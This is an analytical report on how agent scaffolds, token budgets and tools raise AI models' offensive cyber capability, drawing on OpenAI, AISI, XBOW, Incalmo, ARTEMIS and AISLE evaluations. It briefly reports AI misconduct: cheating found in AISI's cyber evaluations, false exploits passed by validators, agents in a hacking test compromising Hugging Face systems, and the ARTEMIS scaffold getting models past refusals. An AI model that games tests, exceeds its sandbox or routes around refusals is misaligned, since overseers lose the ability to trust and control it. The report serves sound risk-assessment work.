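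All of this is again progress between models. XBOW came closer to testing a scaffold's effect in May, when *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) kept the model fixed and varied what it could access. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better when it could interact with a live site but not read its code than when it could read the code but not interact with the site, even though every flaw in the benchmark was visible in the code. Safe access to a live target is one of the main things XBOW's scaffold provides. But OpenAI's puzzles and ranges also let a model interact with its target, so this result doesn't show what XBOW's scaffold provides beyond OpenAI's.

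### XBOW's interest in the result

XBOW has a large financial interest in the idea that models need a platform like its own. In March 2026, it announced that it had raised $120 million at a valuation of over $1 billion (XBOW, 2026). By June it was selling GPT-5.5 as part of its product, and Ford (2026), in *GPT-5.5 and XBOW*, told customers that model capability alone is "never the whole story".

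This interest affects some of XBOW's claims more than others. XBOW can plug in any company's model, so it gains little by exaggerating GPT-5's lead over Sonnet and Gemini. It also reported that GPT-5 sometimes produced false exploits that XBOW's validators accepted. The claim that XBOW's platform brought out abilities OpenAI had missed is much more useful for sales, and it is the one XBOW didn't support with a direct comparison. De Moor and Ziegler are more careful in the article's text than in its headline, and say they do not dispute OpenAI's assessment.

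There is also some doubt about how serious the flaws are. Ziegler (2026) reports in *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong* that XBOW's agents found and submitted over 1,060 flaws through HackerOne, with humans reviewing them only before submission. In *GPT-5 is not a good web application tester in 2025*, the blogger strayvoltage suspects that most were simple application bugs and points to one that may have been the simplest possible flaw of its type. This is one practitioner's opinion, but XBOW's total is not evidence against it, because the total doesn't measure severity.

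### GPT-5 in live hacking contests

Palisade Research, which studies AI hacking capabilities, tested GPT-5 without any special scaffold in three live capture-the-flag contests (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025, *GPT-5 at CTFs*). Its researchers pasted the puzzles into ChatGPT with a short prompt or used Codex. The organisers had written the puzzles for these contests, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

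| Contest | GPT-5's place | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| ASIS CTF qualifier | 25th | 368 |
| CorCTF | 49th | 474 |
| snakeCTF qualifier | 43rd | 518 |

In the ASIS contest, one of the hardest of the year, GPT-5 finished between the teams then ranked third and seventh in the world. It broke one signature scheme in 35 minutes. Only 8% of teams broke that scheme, and the median human time was almost six hours.

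GPT-5's rankings look more impressive than the number of puzzles it solved. It solved ten across the three contests, or about three per contest, so most of the teams ranked below it must have solved very few. ChatGPT sometimes gave a wrong solution and corrected it after seeing the error message, so a person was doing a small part of the scaffold's work. Palisade did not enter o3 or any other model, so its results cannot show whether OpenAI was right to rate GPT-5 and o3 as equal.

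They do show that ordinary users could get expert-level work out of GPT-5 on some puzzles with very little effort. The three solutions that Palisade describes in detail came from GPT-5 Pro, a setting that uses more computation by working in parallel. OpenAI had not repeated its safety tests in that setting, because it considered the standard version's results a strong proxy. That may be true for refusals, but it is a weaker assumption for hacking, where parallel attempts can raise the success rate. Reworr and colleagues still thought that AI systems needed scaffolding and human guidance to turn single exploits into a complete attack.

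### Was "not High" the wrong judgment?

OpenAI's High threshold covers models that can automate either whole attacks or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. XBOW's results have little bearing on whole attacks, because its agents work within agreed limits and Ziegler acknowledges that, after breaking in, they do not go on to spread across a network and steal data.

The case against OpenAI's judgment is stronger on the discovery of flaws. XBOW's agent with GPT-5 found and exploited weaknesses in live websites without human help, which on a plain reading is close to the threshold OpenAI described. But the threshold also requires a model to remove an existing bottleneck, and XBOW's agent was already doing this work with Sonnet and Gemini. In November 2025, three months after XBOW's report, OpenAI also wrote that flaws in web applications have limited operational relevance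 compared with flaws in operating systems. XBOW's examples are all web flaws, so they fall short under that interpretation, though an outsider could fairly complain that the GPT-5 system card had not mentioned it.

OpenAI's later decisions are better evidence of where the threshold was. In November it judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was still not High, although the model scored 76% on the puzzles and passed most of the ranges. A better scaffold would have had to raise GPT-5's puzzle score by 49 points just to match that result, so the judgment on GPT-5 was probably right by OpenAI's own standard. This argument depends on OpenAI having kept the same standard while it changed its tests, and it has not published the scores that count as High.

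OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on February 5, 2026. The model, GPT-5.3-Codex, was the first to pass all three tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026): professional-level hacking puzzles, a set of web application flaws called CVE-Bench, and cyber ranges. OpenAI considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for High. It wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out. But according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

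On March 5, GPT-5.4 Thinking became the first general-purpose model that OpenAI treated as High in this area. It passed 11 of 15 ranges, one fewer than GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) again described the results as a lower bound that other scaffolds could exceed. That caveat mattered less now that the High safeguards were in place.

The margin had been much narrower for the model just before these two. GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of High because its attacks were not consistent enough. OpenAI tested consistency with CVE-Bench, on which GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference was about three successes in 102 attempts. The models were further apart on the ranges, where GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 of 15 and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12. But if consistency was the only test that GPT-5.2-Codex failed, a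 scaffold that added three or four points would have changed OpenAI's judgment.

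## Cyber ranges: longer runs and larger budgets

GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of the High threshold, but a few more successes might have been enough to reach it. A customer may be able to get them with a scaffold that is no cleverer but lets the model work for longer. The best evidence on this comes from cyber ranges, where the UK's AISI has run models with budgets of up to 100 million tokens.

### AISI's ranges

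AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company's network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes the network as having about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

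AISI reports the average number of steps a model completes over several runs. The steps form a chain, so an agent that can't get past step 12 earns no credit for later steps it might have managed. It may have stalled because it lacks some hacking skill or because it can't keep to a plan over a long run, and AISI warns that the step counts alone don't show which. The cause matters for G, the gain that customers add, because a scaffold that keeps better records can help an agent that loses track of its plan but does much less for one that lacks the skill.

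The range is also easier than a well-run company's network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), it has no active defenders or defensive software, and the agent faces no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. A high score therefore shows that a model can attack a small, poorly defended network once someone has given it access. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some scores may be too high.

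### From 10 million tokens to 100 million

AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that scores were still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI repeats the 59% figure in its advice to evaluators but doesn't say whether the gain is relative or in percentage points.

The "up to 59%" gain has to be relative. A gain of 59 percentage points on a 32-step attack would be about 19 steps, but Claude Opus 4.6, the best model AISI had tested before April 2026, averaged only 16 steps in total at 100 million tokens. It had averaged 9.8 at 10 million tokens, so its relative gain was about 60%, or 19 percentage points. The "up to 59%" figure therefore probably comes from Opus 4.6.

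The samples are small. In the results AISI published in April, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten runs with the full 100 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex each had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million. GPT-5.3-Codex had ten runs up to 10 million and five up to 100 million. For four of these six models, the curve above 10 million tokens is therefore based on only five runs per model.

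A 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. A tenfold increase in budget is just over three doublings, so Opus 4.6 gained roughly two steps per doubling. If that rate continued, the model would need more than eight further doublings to finish the attack, and each attempt would cost about $30,000. The rate might not continue, because a single step beyond the model's ability would stop it at any budget.

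Newer models needed far fewer tokens to get as far. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps with the same 100 million tokens, so switching to it from Opus 4.6 added about as many steps as giving Opus 4.6 ten times the budget had. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the whole attack.

| Model | Average steps, out of 32 | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 0 |
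| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 |

The Kimi K3 result comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kimi K3 averaged only one step more than Opus 4.6, but it completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The other nine must have averaged about 15 steps, slightly fewer than Opus 4.6's average. An average can hide a rare complete success, which is the result a company under attack would care about most.

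Scores have risen quickly since then. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, compared with one of ten in the results OpenAI published when it released the model, but that difference could easily be chance.

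By July, the two most reliable models were completing the attack in six and seven of ten attempts, and the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 come closest to finishing it on average. Because the best models have so few steps left to gain, this range can no longer show much of what a larger budget would add to their performance.

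Results on AISI's shorter tasks, each testing one hacking skill, suggest that the effect of the token budget is growing. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), a collaboration with Irregular, compared older models with models from November 2025. The older models gained relatively little from larger budgets, while the newer ones kept improving. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In May, AISI again found that recent models benefited disproportionately from more tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, and all six without the cap.

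The gap between scaffolds has narrowed on ordinary coding, and METR found that quadrupling Claude Code's budget barely changed its result. A developer can't assume the same is true of hacking. One likely reason for the difference is that an agent can usually check whether an attack has worked, so it can use extra tokens to try again and stop once one succeeds.

### Why a long run needs compaction

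A larger budget helps only if the scaffold can keep the run going once the record of the work fills the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. The scaffold resends the whole record at every turn, so each turn uses more of the budget as the record grows.

Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens and each turn adds 2,000, so the record fills it after 100 turns. The model rereads the whole record each turn, so it reads 2,000 tokens, then 4,000, and so on up to 200,000, or about 10 million in total. An agent with a budget of 100 million tokens would have used a tenth of it and have no room to continue.

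Compaction replaces old text with a summary. If the scaffold deleted the oldest text instead, the agent would lose its record of which machines it had explored and which approaches had failed, and would waste tokens finding out again. If the summary takes 20,000 tokens, the agent has room for another 90 turns before the scaffold has to summarise again, and the full budget lasts for about 900 turns. A summary inevitably loses some detail, which may turn out to be important later.

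For this reason, AISI used compaction in its 50-million-token experiment. Its budget results therefore partly reflect the scaffold, and AISI says it can't precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. A customer who raised the budget in a scaffold without compaction or something similar might gain very little.

GPT-5.5 did better with compaction on OpenAI's own ranges, and OpenAI concluded that testing without it would understate what some models can do. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model passed 14 of 15 ranges, compared with 11 for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 12 for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI attributes the higher score to GPT-5.5's persistence. These scores come from different models, so the rise from 11 to 14 does not measure what compaction added.

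OpenAI's scoring rule would also hide much of the benefit. A model passes a range if any of 16 attempts succeeds. If compaction doubled the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 40%, an attacker would need half as many attempts on average, but the chance of passing would rise only from about 97% to nearly 100%.

### What a success costs

If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker who makes N attempts pays Nc and gets about Np successes. The average cost of a success is therefore

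Nc / Np = c / p.

Kimi K3 completed AISI's range in one of ten attempts. At $85 an attempt, AISI's figure for Opus 4.6, a success would cost $850 on average. Kimi K3's price will differ, but even at ten times the Opus 4.6 figure, a success would cost $8,500, which a criminal group could easily afford for a valuable target. Nine failures in ten would therefore offer little protection, though a developer would be right to call the model unreliable.

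An attacker may also need more than ten attempts. At a success rate of 10%, ten attempts all fail about 35% of the time, and it takes 22 attempts, or about $1,900, to have a 90% chance of at least one success. The success rate itself is a larger source of uncertainty. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%, so at $85 an attempt, the average cost of a success could be as low as $190 or as high as $34,000. Ten runs can therefore show that a model can complete the attack, but they can't give a reliable estimate of what a success costs.

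The formula leaves out the cost of failure on a real network. In AISI's range, every attempt starts afresh, but a real defender may notice a failed attack and shut the attacker out. If each failure cost the attacker $5,000 in lost access and one attempt in ten succeeded, each success would cost about $46,000 on average, $45,000 of it from the nine failures. A defender who detects attacks can raise the attacker's cost per success far more than the model's developer can by charging more for tokens.

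A success rate averaged over many tasks can also be misleading. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 66.7% of single attempts at AISI's expert-level tasks and solved 90.5% of the tasks within five attempts. If every attempt had a 66.7% chance of success, it would have solved 99.6% within five. Some tasks are evidently much harder for the model than others, and solving those takes more attempts than the average suggests.

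Irregular proposed cost per success as a measure of whether an attack is economically feasible, and AISI recommends calculating it at several budgets. With a very small budget, almost every attempt fails, so each success is expensive. The cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to agents that have already made a fatal mistake. Suppose agents use their whole budget, and doubling it raises the success rate from 10% to 20%, while doubling it again raises the rate to 30%. The first doubling leaves the cost per success unchanged, and the second raises it by a third.

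AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. An attacker could instead use the 50 million tokens for 25 short attempts. If those attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 72% of the time. But on the tasks that can be solved only after 10 million tokens, any number of shorter attempts would fail. A developer that wants to know what a funded attacker could do has to test both long runs and many short ones.

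These prices are low by the standards of security work. AISI paid an average of about $10 per run on its shorter tasks at the 50-million-token limit, and never more than $60. Open models can be cheaper. AISI estimates that a full 100-million-token run on the range costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one Opus 4.6 run costs as much as about 70 DeepSeek runs. But DeepSeek didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model released seven months earlier, and running a model more times doesn't help if p is zero.

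Newer models reduce the cost per success mainly by succeeding more often. In Irregular's tests on long attack scenarios, GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 26%, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4. The cost per success fell by a factor of 2.7, and the higher success rate is enough to explain all of that.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it rated the model High in cybersecurity but below Critical, the level at which a model can attack well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI had used a large budget to look for evidence of Critical ability. GPT-5.5 worked for days at a time on widely used, well-defended software, in a scaffold that ran many lines of investigation in parallel and used verifiers to check the results. It found credible flaws but did not turn any into a complete working attack.

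OpenAI wrote that the model had searched broadly enough and that its main obstacle was judging which leads deserved more work. If so, a customer with a larger budget would mostly have gotten more searching, which the model already did well. This explanation supports "below the threshold" better than a low score alone would, because it gives a reason to expect a small G.

OpenAI reached a different conclusion about Astra, its next major model, which was still in development. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in the model, citing internal tests from the previous few days and expert assessments. It gave no scores and did not name the scaffold, token budget or running time, so outsiders could not tell how much effort the result had taken.

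Although a Critical rating would halt development, OpenAI accepted a substantial delay based on preliminary evidence. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On August 18, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that many of these workloads were still paused and that the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was on hold. Some Astra training continued under the new rules.

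OpenAI had another reason to slow down. AI agents taking one of its hacking tests had recently compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The delay is therefore weaker evidence of how OpenAI would respond to a threshold judgment alone.

On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger safeguards and limits on who could use its most advanced hacking abilities. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High.

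| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test of flaws in software like that used in its own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Analysis of programs without their source code, four attempts each | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Irregular's attacks on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Irregular's long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected the model remembered some of the flaws from its training data. The company built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol, using far fewer tokens, and it exploited two flaws nobody had reported before.

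The most direct evidence came from tests on a widely used web browser and an operating system. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety and checked its results, but they were not allowed to give it ideas or steer its research. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser copy it had attacked lacked some of the released version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the released version. It produced a working attack on the operating system within 12 hours.

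According to the system card, Astra worked in the standard version of OpenAI's Codex, at a very high reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 subagents (further agents that take on parts of the task). If all 64 had worked throughout, the 41 hours on the browser would have amounted to about 2,600 hours of agent time. OpenAI gives no token count, price or success rate over repeated attempts for these runs, so nobody outside the company can calculate c/p for them.

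Astra produced a complete attack in standard Codex, a general coding product, so it didn't need a special attack platform. GPT-5.5 had failed to do this in a scaffold built for this research. The targets and budgets may have differed, but most of the improvement probably came from the model.

OpenAI's public summary of the finding says Astra can do this work "with the right tools and access", and the system card warns that longer runs or different scaffolds could bring out more capability than the tests did. This warning doesn't weaken the finding, because the model is already past the threshold and a customer's better scaffold can only move it further past.

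The threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems, though, and OpenAI's supervised tests covered only a browser and an operating system. Irregular used Astra to find new flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model failed to solve most of the medium and hard challenges and solved none in the hardest group. OpenAI therefore had to generalise from a few successes. That seems reasonable, since Irregular's scores are lower bounds too, and Astra's failures do not negate the attacks that worked.

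## Purpose-built tools in network security research

Astra built its working attacks in an ordinary coding product, so that result shows little about what specialised tools can add. Several research groups have tested this more directly by keeping the model the same and changing its tools. They found much larger gains in attacks on whole networks than those seen in the coding comparisons.

### Incalmo

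In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) first asked why models fail at attacks that cross many machines. They gave three leading models a command line and a prompt written with an expert from a leading AI company, then compared the logs with worked solutions. Between 47% and 90% of the models' actions were irrelevant to the attack. The models also got many of the relevant steps wrong, and one early mistake could prevent them from reaching the rest of the network.

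Incalmo, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, has the model choose among five high-level tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, instead of writing commands. Ordinary software then carries out the tasks using known exploits. Other software records what the agent has found and works out which machines it could reach next.

Singer and colleagues tested this on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, giving the agent five tries of up to 75 minutes on each. A network counted as a success if the agent captured at least one important file or machine in any try.

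| System | Model | Successful networks |
|---|---|---|
| Command line with expert prompt | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 of 40 |
| Incalmo | Claude Sonnet 4 | 37 of 40 |
| Incalmo | Ten models from three companies | 6 to 9 of 10, depending on the model |
| Incalmo without the high-level tasks | The same ten models | 0 of 10 |
| Incalmo with a model carrying out the tasks | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 of 3 |

With Sonnet 4 in both systems, Incalmo's success rate was 85 percentage points higher than the command-line agent's. Incalmo succeeded in all five tries on 28 networks and the command-line agent did so on none, so the lenient definition of success doesn't explain the gap. But even counting all five tries together, Incalmo captured every important asset on only nine networks.

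The model mattered much less than its tools. On a network based on the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, the small Claude Haiku 3.5 took the data from every database when it had Incalmo, while the larger Sonnet 4 got only one file when it had a command line.

Most of Incalmo's gain depended on the high-level tasks. When Singer and colleagues replaced them with 19 low-level actions, no model succeeded on any of the ten networks. That test may exaggerate the importance of the high-level tasks, because it limited the models to those 19 actions, and models with an unrestricted command line had succeeded a few times. Without access to the record-keeping and route-finding software, models succeeded on between one and five fewer of the ten networks.

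In another test, Sonnet 3.5 carried out the tasks itself, with at most ten interactions for each, and failed on all three networks. When it took over only one kind of task, it could succeed on all three networks with some kinds but not others.

These networks had no active defenders, and every flaw was already known. The same researchers built both the tool and the benchmark. Anthropic, which took part in the research, acknowledged in a summary of earlier results that the team had built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind, and that threatening real networks would require new tools. Incalmo didn't overturn a threshold judgment, because Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold and OpenAI's High threshold for whole attacks concerns better-defended targets.

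Anthropic later repeated part of the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5, using only a command line and standard security software. The model completed the Equifax attack in two of five tries, while Sonnet 3.5 could not complete it without Incalmo. Sonnet 4.5 still made no meaningful progress on five of nine networks. The newer model could do part of Incalmo's job unaided, but using the toolkit still offered much of the gain.

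### ARTEMIS on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on a real network. A large research university let ten security professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in its computer science networks, which have about 8,000 machines. One agent was ARTEMIS, a scaffold that researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the security company Gray Swan AI built for penetration testing. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns jobs to subagents, each with its own instructions. The scaffold uses compaction during long runs and checks findings before it submits them.

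Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty and for severity.

| Entrant | Model | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | | 13 of 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS | Several, with Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents | 9 of 11 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | | 3 of 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 23.6 |
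| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |

The version of ARTEMIS that used several models came second overall, but nobody ran the same mix of models in another scaffold. Only the GPT-5 results compare scaffolds using the same model. GPT-5 outscored five of the ten professionals when run in ARTEMIS, two in Codex and none in CyAgent, a scaffold from earlier academic research on hacking exercises.

The gap in valid findings is smaller: ARTEMIS had six and the other two had four each. ARTEMIS led Codex by 14.6 points, 11.6 of them from technical difficulty, so its findings were harder to make but only slightly more severe in total. Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours, while Lin and colleagues scored ten hours of ARTEMIS's work. A customer could have restarted Codex many times in ten hours, and the study doesn't show what more runs would have found. The sample was too small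 for statistical tests.

On Cybench, the set of hacking exercises, GPT-5 scored 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. A developer that estimated G from those exercises would have concluded that ARTEMIS adds almost nothing. But on the live network, GPT-5 scored nearly three times as high in ARTEMIS as in CyAgent. The exercises involve one machine at a time, so a scaffold can do little to help with planning or keeping track of a large network. A small gap on them is therefore poor evidence of how much a scaffold would help in a long attack.

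Two other scaffolds, Claude Code and MAPTA, found nothing because their models refused the task, but the same models did not refuse in ARTEMIS. The gain from avoiding refusals matters less for judging whether a model has reached a threshold if the developer tests a version that hardly ever refuses, as OpenAI does. It still shows that a scaffold can defeat a safeguard without adding any skill.

Incalmo, running GPT-5, also found nothing. It stalled early, which Lin and colleagues attribute to its rigid set of tasks. Incalmo's designers had not built it to report many kinds of weakness, so the comparison is a little unfair. Still, its success on 37 of 40 simulated networks evidently did not carry over to this one.

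ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour with GPT-5 and $59 with the mixture of models, compared with $60 for a professional. The ten hours that counted would have cost about $182 with GPT-5, or $30 for each valid finding. This excludes the cost of separating its six valid reports from five invalid ones and of having a researcher watch the agents throughout.

ARTEMIS may also not have gotten all it could from the model. Lin and colleagues picked four flaws that professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave the GPT-5 version hints of varying detail. It found each flaw at least once. This suggests that the agent had trouble identifying where to look, a problem that a customer's scaffold could reduce.

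The ARTEMIS result is stronger evidence against OpenAI's "not High" judgment on GPT-5 than the web flaws XBOW found, because it comes from a varied network with ordinary security rules. I still wouldn't call the judgment wrong on this evidence.

The university's staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. ARTEMIS also tended to report a weakness and move on, while the best professionals used the weaknesses they found to get further into the network.

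### AISLE and the flaws credited to Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, which had found serious flaws in widely used software. AISLE, a security company in Prague, sells a system that looks for such flaws using models from several developers. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the advantage in this work comes from the system around the model.

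Fort isolated the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight small, cheap models. All eight detected a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Their results differed on a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, reconstructed the whole problem, while Qwen3 32B classified the code as robust.

Critics objected that showing a model the right code removes the need to search for it, which is a large part of the work in a project with thousands of files. Fort had acknowledged both this limit and the hints in some prompts. Another weakness was that a model that called all code vulnerable would have passed the original FreeBSD test. When Fort showed the models the repaired FreeBSD code, most of them often reported that it was still vulnerable, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right about both versions every time.

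In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, measured how much the narrowing helped by giving models either the whole file or just the function with the flaw. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with eight attempts each, named the right flaw as their main finding.

| Flaw | Whole file | Single function |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | 2 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
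| OpenBSD | 0 of 24 | 16 of 24 |

The objection to Fort's first test is therefore correct. Even the whole-file test spared the models the job of choosing a file.

Fort had already published a better experiment by then, in *System Over Model*. It used nano-analyzer, a simple public tool that has a cheap model examine every file in a project separately and then check its own findings. When six models used the tool on the whole file containing the FreeBSD flaw, they detected the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and correctly passed the repaired version in 17 of 18. GPT-5.4 found the flaw in all three of its runs, compared with two of eight in Semgrep's test. GPT-OSS-20b wrongly flagged the repaired function in all three runs without the tool, but made no such mistake in three runs with it.

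These are close to same-model comparisons, and they suggest the scaffold helped a good deal. But the numbers are small, the scoring rules differ, and Fort had tuned the prompts for the class of flaw that includes this one.

Fort then ran the tool over FreeBSD's entire core, about 35,000 files. It produced hundreds of candidates, and a closer review of the top 30 to 40 found real bugs, at least one of which a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. The experiments cost under $100 in total. This shows that a cheap model can find some unknown bugs without anyone pointing it to the right code. Fort argues that a full scan would also catch the famous FreeBSD flaw, since the tool treats each file separately. But the flaw would have to rank near the top of hundreds of candidates, and Fort reports no test of that or of the harder OpenBSD flaw. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the tool over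 about 50 files with two open models. Both at first appeared to miss the FreeBSD flaw, though a rerun complicated that result.

AISLE's claim to match Mythos Preview at finding flaws rests mainly on public credits for discovering them. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts three FreeBSD flaws credited to each company and, in one release of the encryption software OpenSSL, five credited to AISLE and one to Anthropic. AISLE has a product to sell, and the counts depend on how hard each company looked, which outsiders don't know.

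Fort does not claim to match Mythos Preview at turning flaws into working attacks. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), this ability worried Anthropic most. So AISLE's results don't undermine Anthropic's main reason for restricting the model, or show that GPT-OSS-120b reaches OpenAI's High threshold, which also requires exploitation.

### The model's capability or the toolmaker's?

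Incalmo's designers wrote expert knowledge into its software, so it is hard to say how much of the result is due to the model. Singer and colleagues also ran Caldera, an attack program with more than 1,000 actions and no language model, and it made almost no progress. A large library of actions is evidently not enough without good planning. But they do not report the most useful control, which would be to run Incalmo's own tools with a simple script instead of a model. Incalmo's route-finding software can recommend a next step by itself, so such a script might do fairly well.

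Suppose the script solved none of the 40 networks using the tools without a model. Adding the tools to Sonnet 4 would then raise the total from 3 to 37, so the tools would get credit for 34 networks. Adding Sonnet 4 to the tools would raise the total from 0 to 37, so the model would get credit for all 37. Both calculations are correct because most of the successes need both the model and the tools, and there is no single right way to divide the credit. If the script solved 30 networks, the model would add only 7, and it would be misleading to call the result a capability of the model.

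A good general agent is another useful control. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran GPT-5 in three coding agents, without any specialised security scaffold, on 104 web hacking challenges published by XBOW. Codex solved 70 in the first pass, Pi 58 and OpenCode 57. Over two passes, Codex solved 81. Dhakal and colleagues conclude that specialised scaffolds can measurably improve results, but that repeated runs of a plain agent match or beat some of the scaffolds' published scores. Many claims about specialised scaffolds probably credit the toolmaker with results the model would have achieved anyway with a second attempt.

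Scaffolds also seem to contribute less as models improve. For *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) wrote a scaffold of only 630 lines and tested it on a simulated company network with common weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash each took over the whole network in three of five runs. Happe and Cito ask whether specialised security scaffolds are only a temporary remedy for weak models, though they still expect such scaffolds to help small models.

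How much of a result is due to the tool rather than the model matters when a developer or government decides what to restrict. All ten models succeeded on most of the networks they attempted with Incalmo, so withholding the best of them would not have stopped an attacker who had the toolkit. Knowing the source of a result also helps predict how far it will carry over to other targets. A model's own skill is more likely to transfer than expertise written into a tool, which covers the situations its makers anticipated, as Incalmo's failure on the university network suggests.

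Once a tool is public, the division of credit between tool and model matters much less for estimating risk. The code for Incalmo, ARTEMIS and nano-analyzer is free to download, so an attacker gets the toolmaker's expertise along with the model's capabilities. The condition S + G < T depends on the combined performance of tool and model. While a tool is private, the skill needed to build it still limits who can benefit, but some attackers have that skill. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed, the human operators built their own attack framework around Claude Code.

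### Biology

There is little public evidence that outside scaffolds raise a model's biological capabilities. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) reports that putting a model in an agent scaffold can raise its results on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons. This compares the same model with and without a scaffold, but answering questions is very different from making a weapon. *ABC-Bench* (2026) argues that biosecurity tests should run models as agents with tools and cover several steps on the path to harm. That is a good reason to run same-model comparisons, but the paper does not measure G.

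Biology seems to have no public equivalent of the Incalmo experiment. Such a study would have one model attempt the same realistic biological task in a developer's scaffold and in a stronger one from outside. Existing work doesn't allow an estimate of the difference either. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing studies of how much AI helps people, because they range from written tests to supervised laboratory work.

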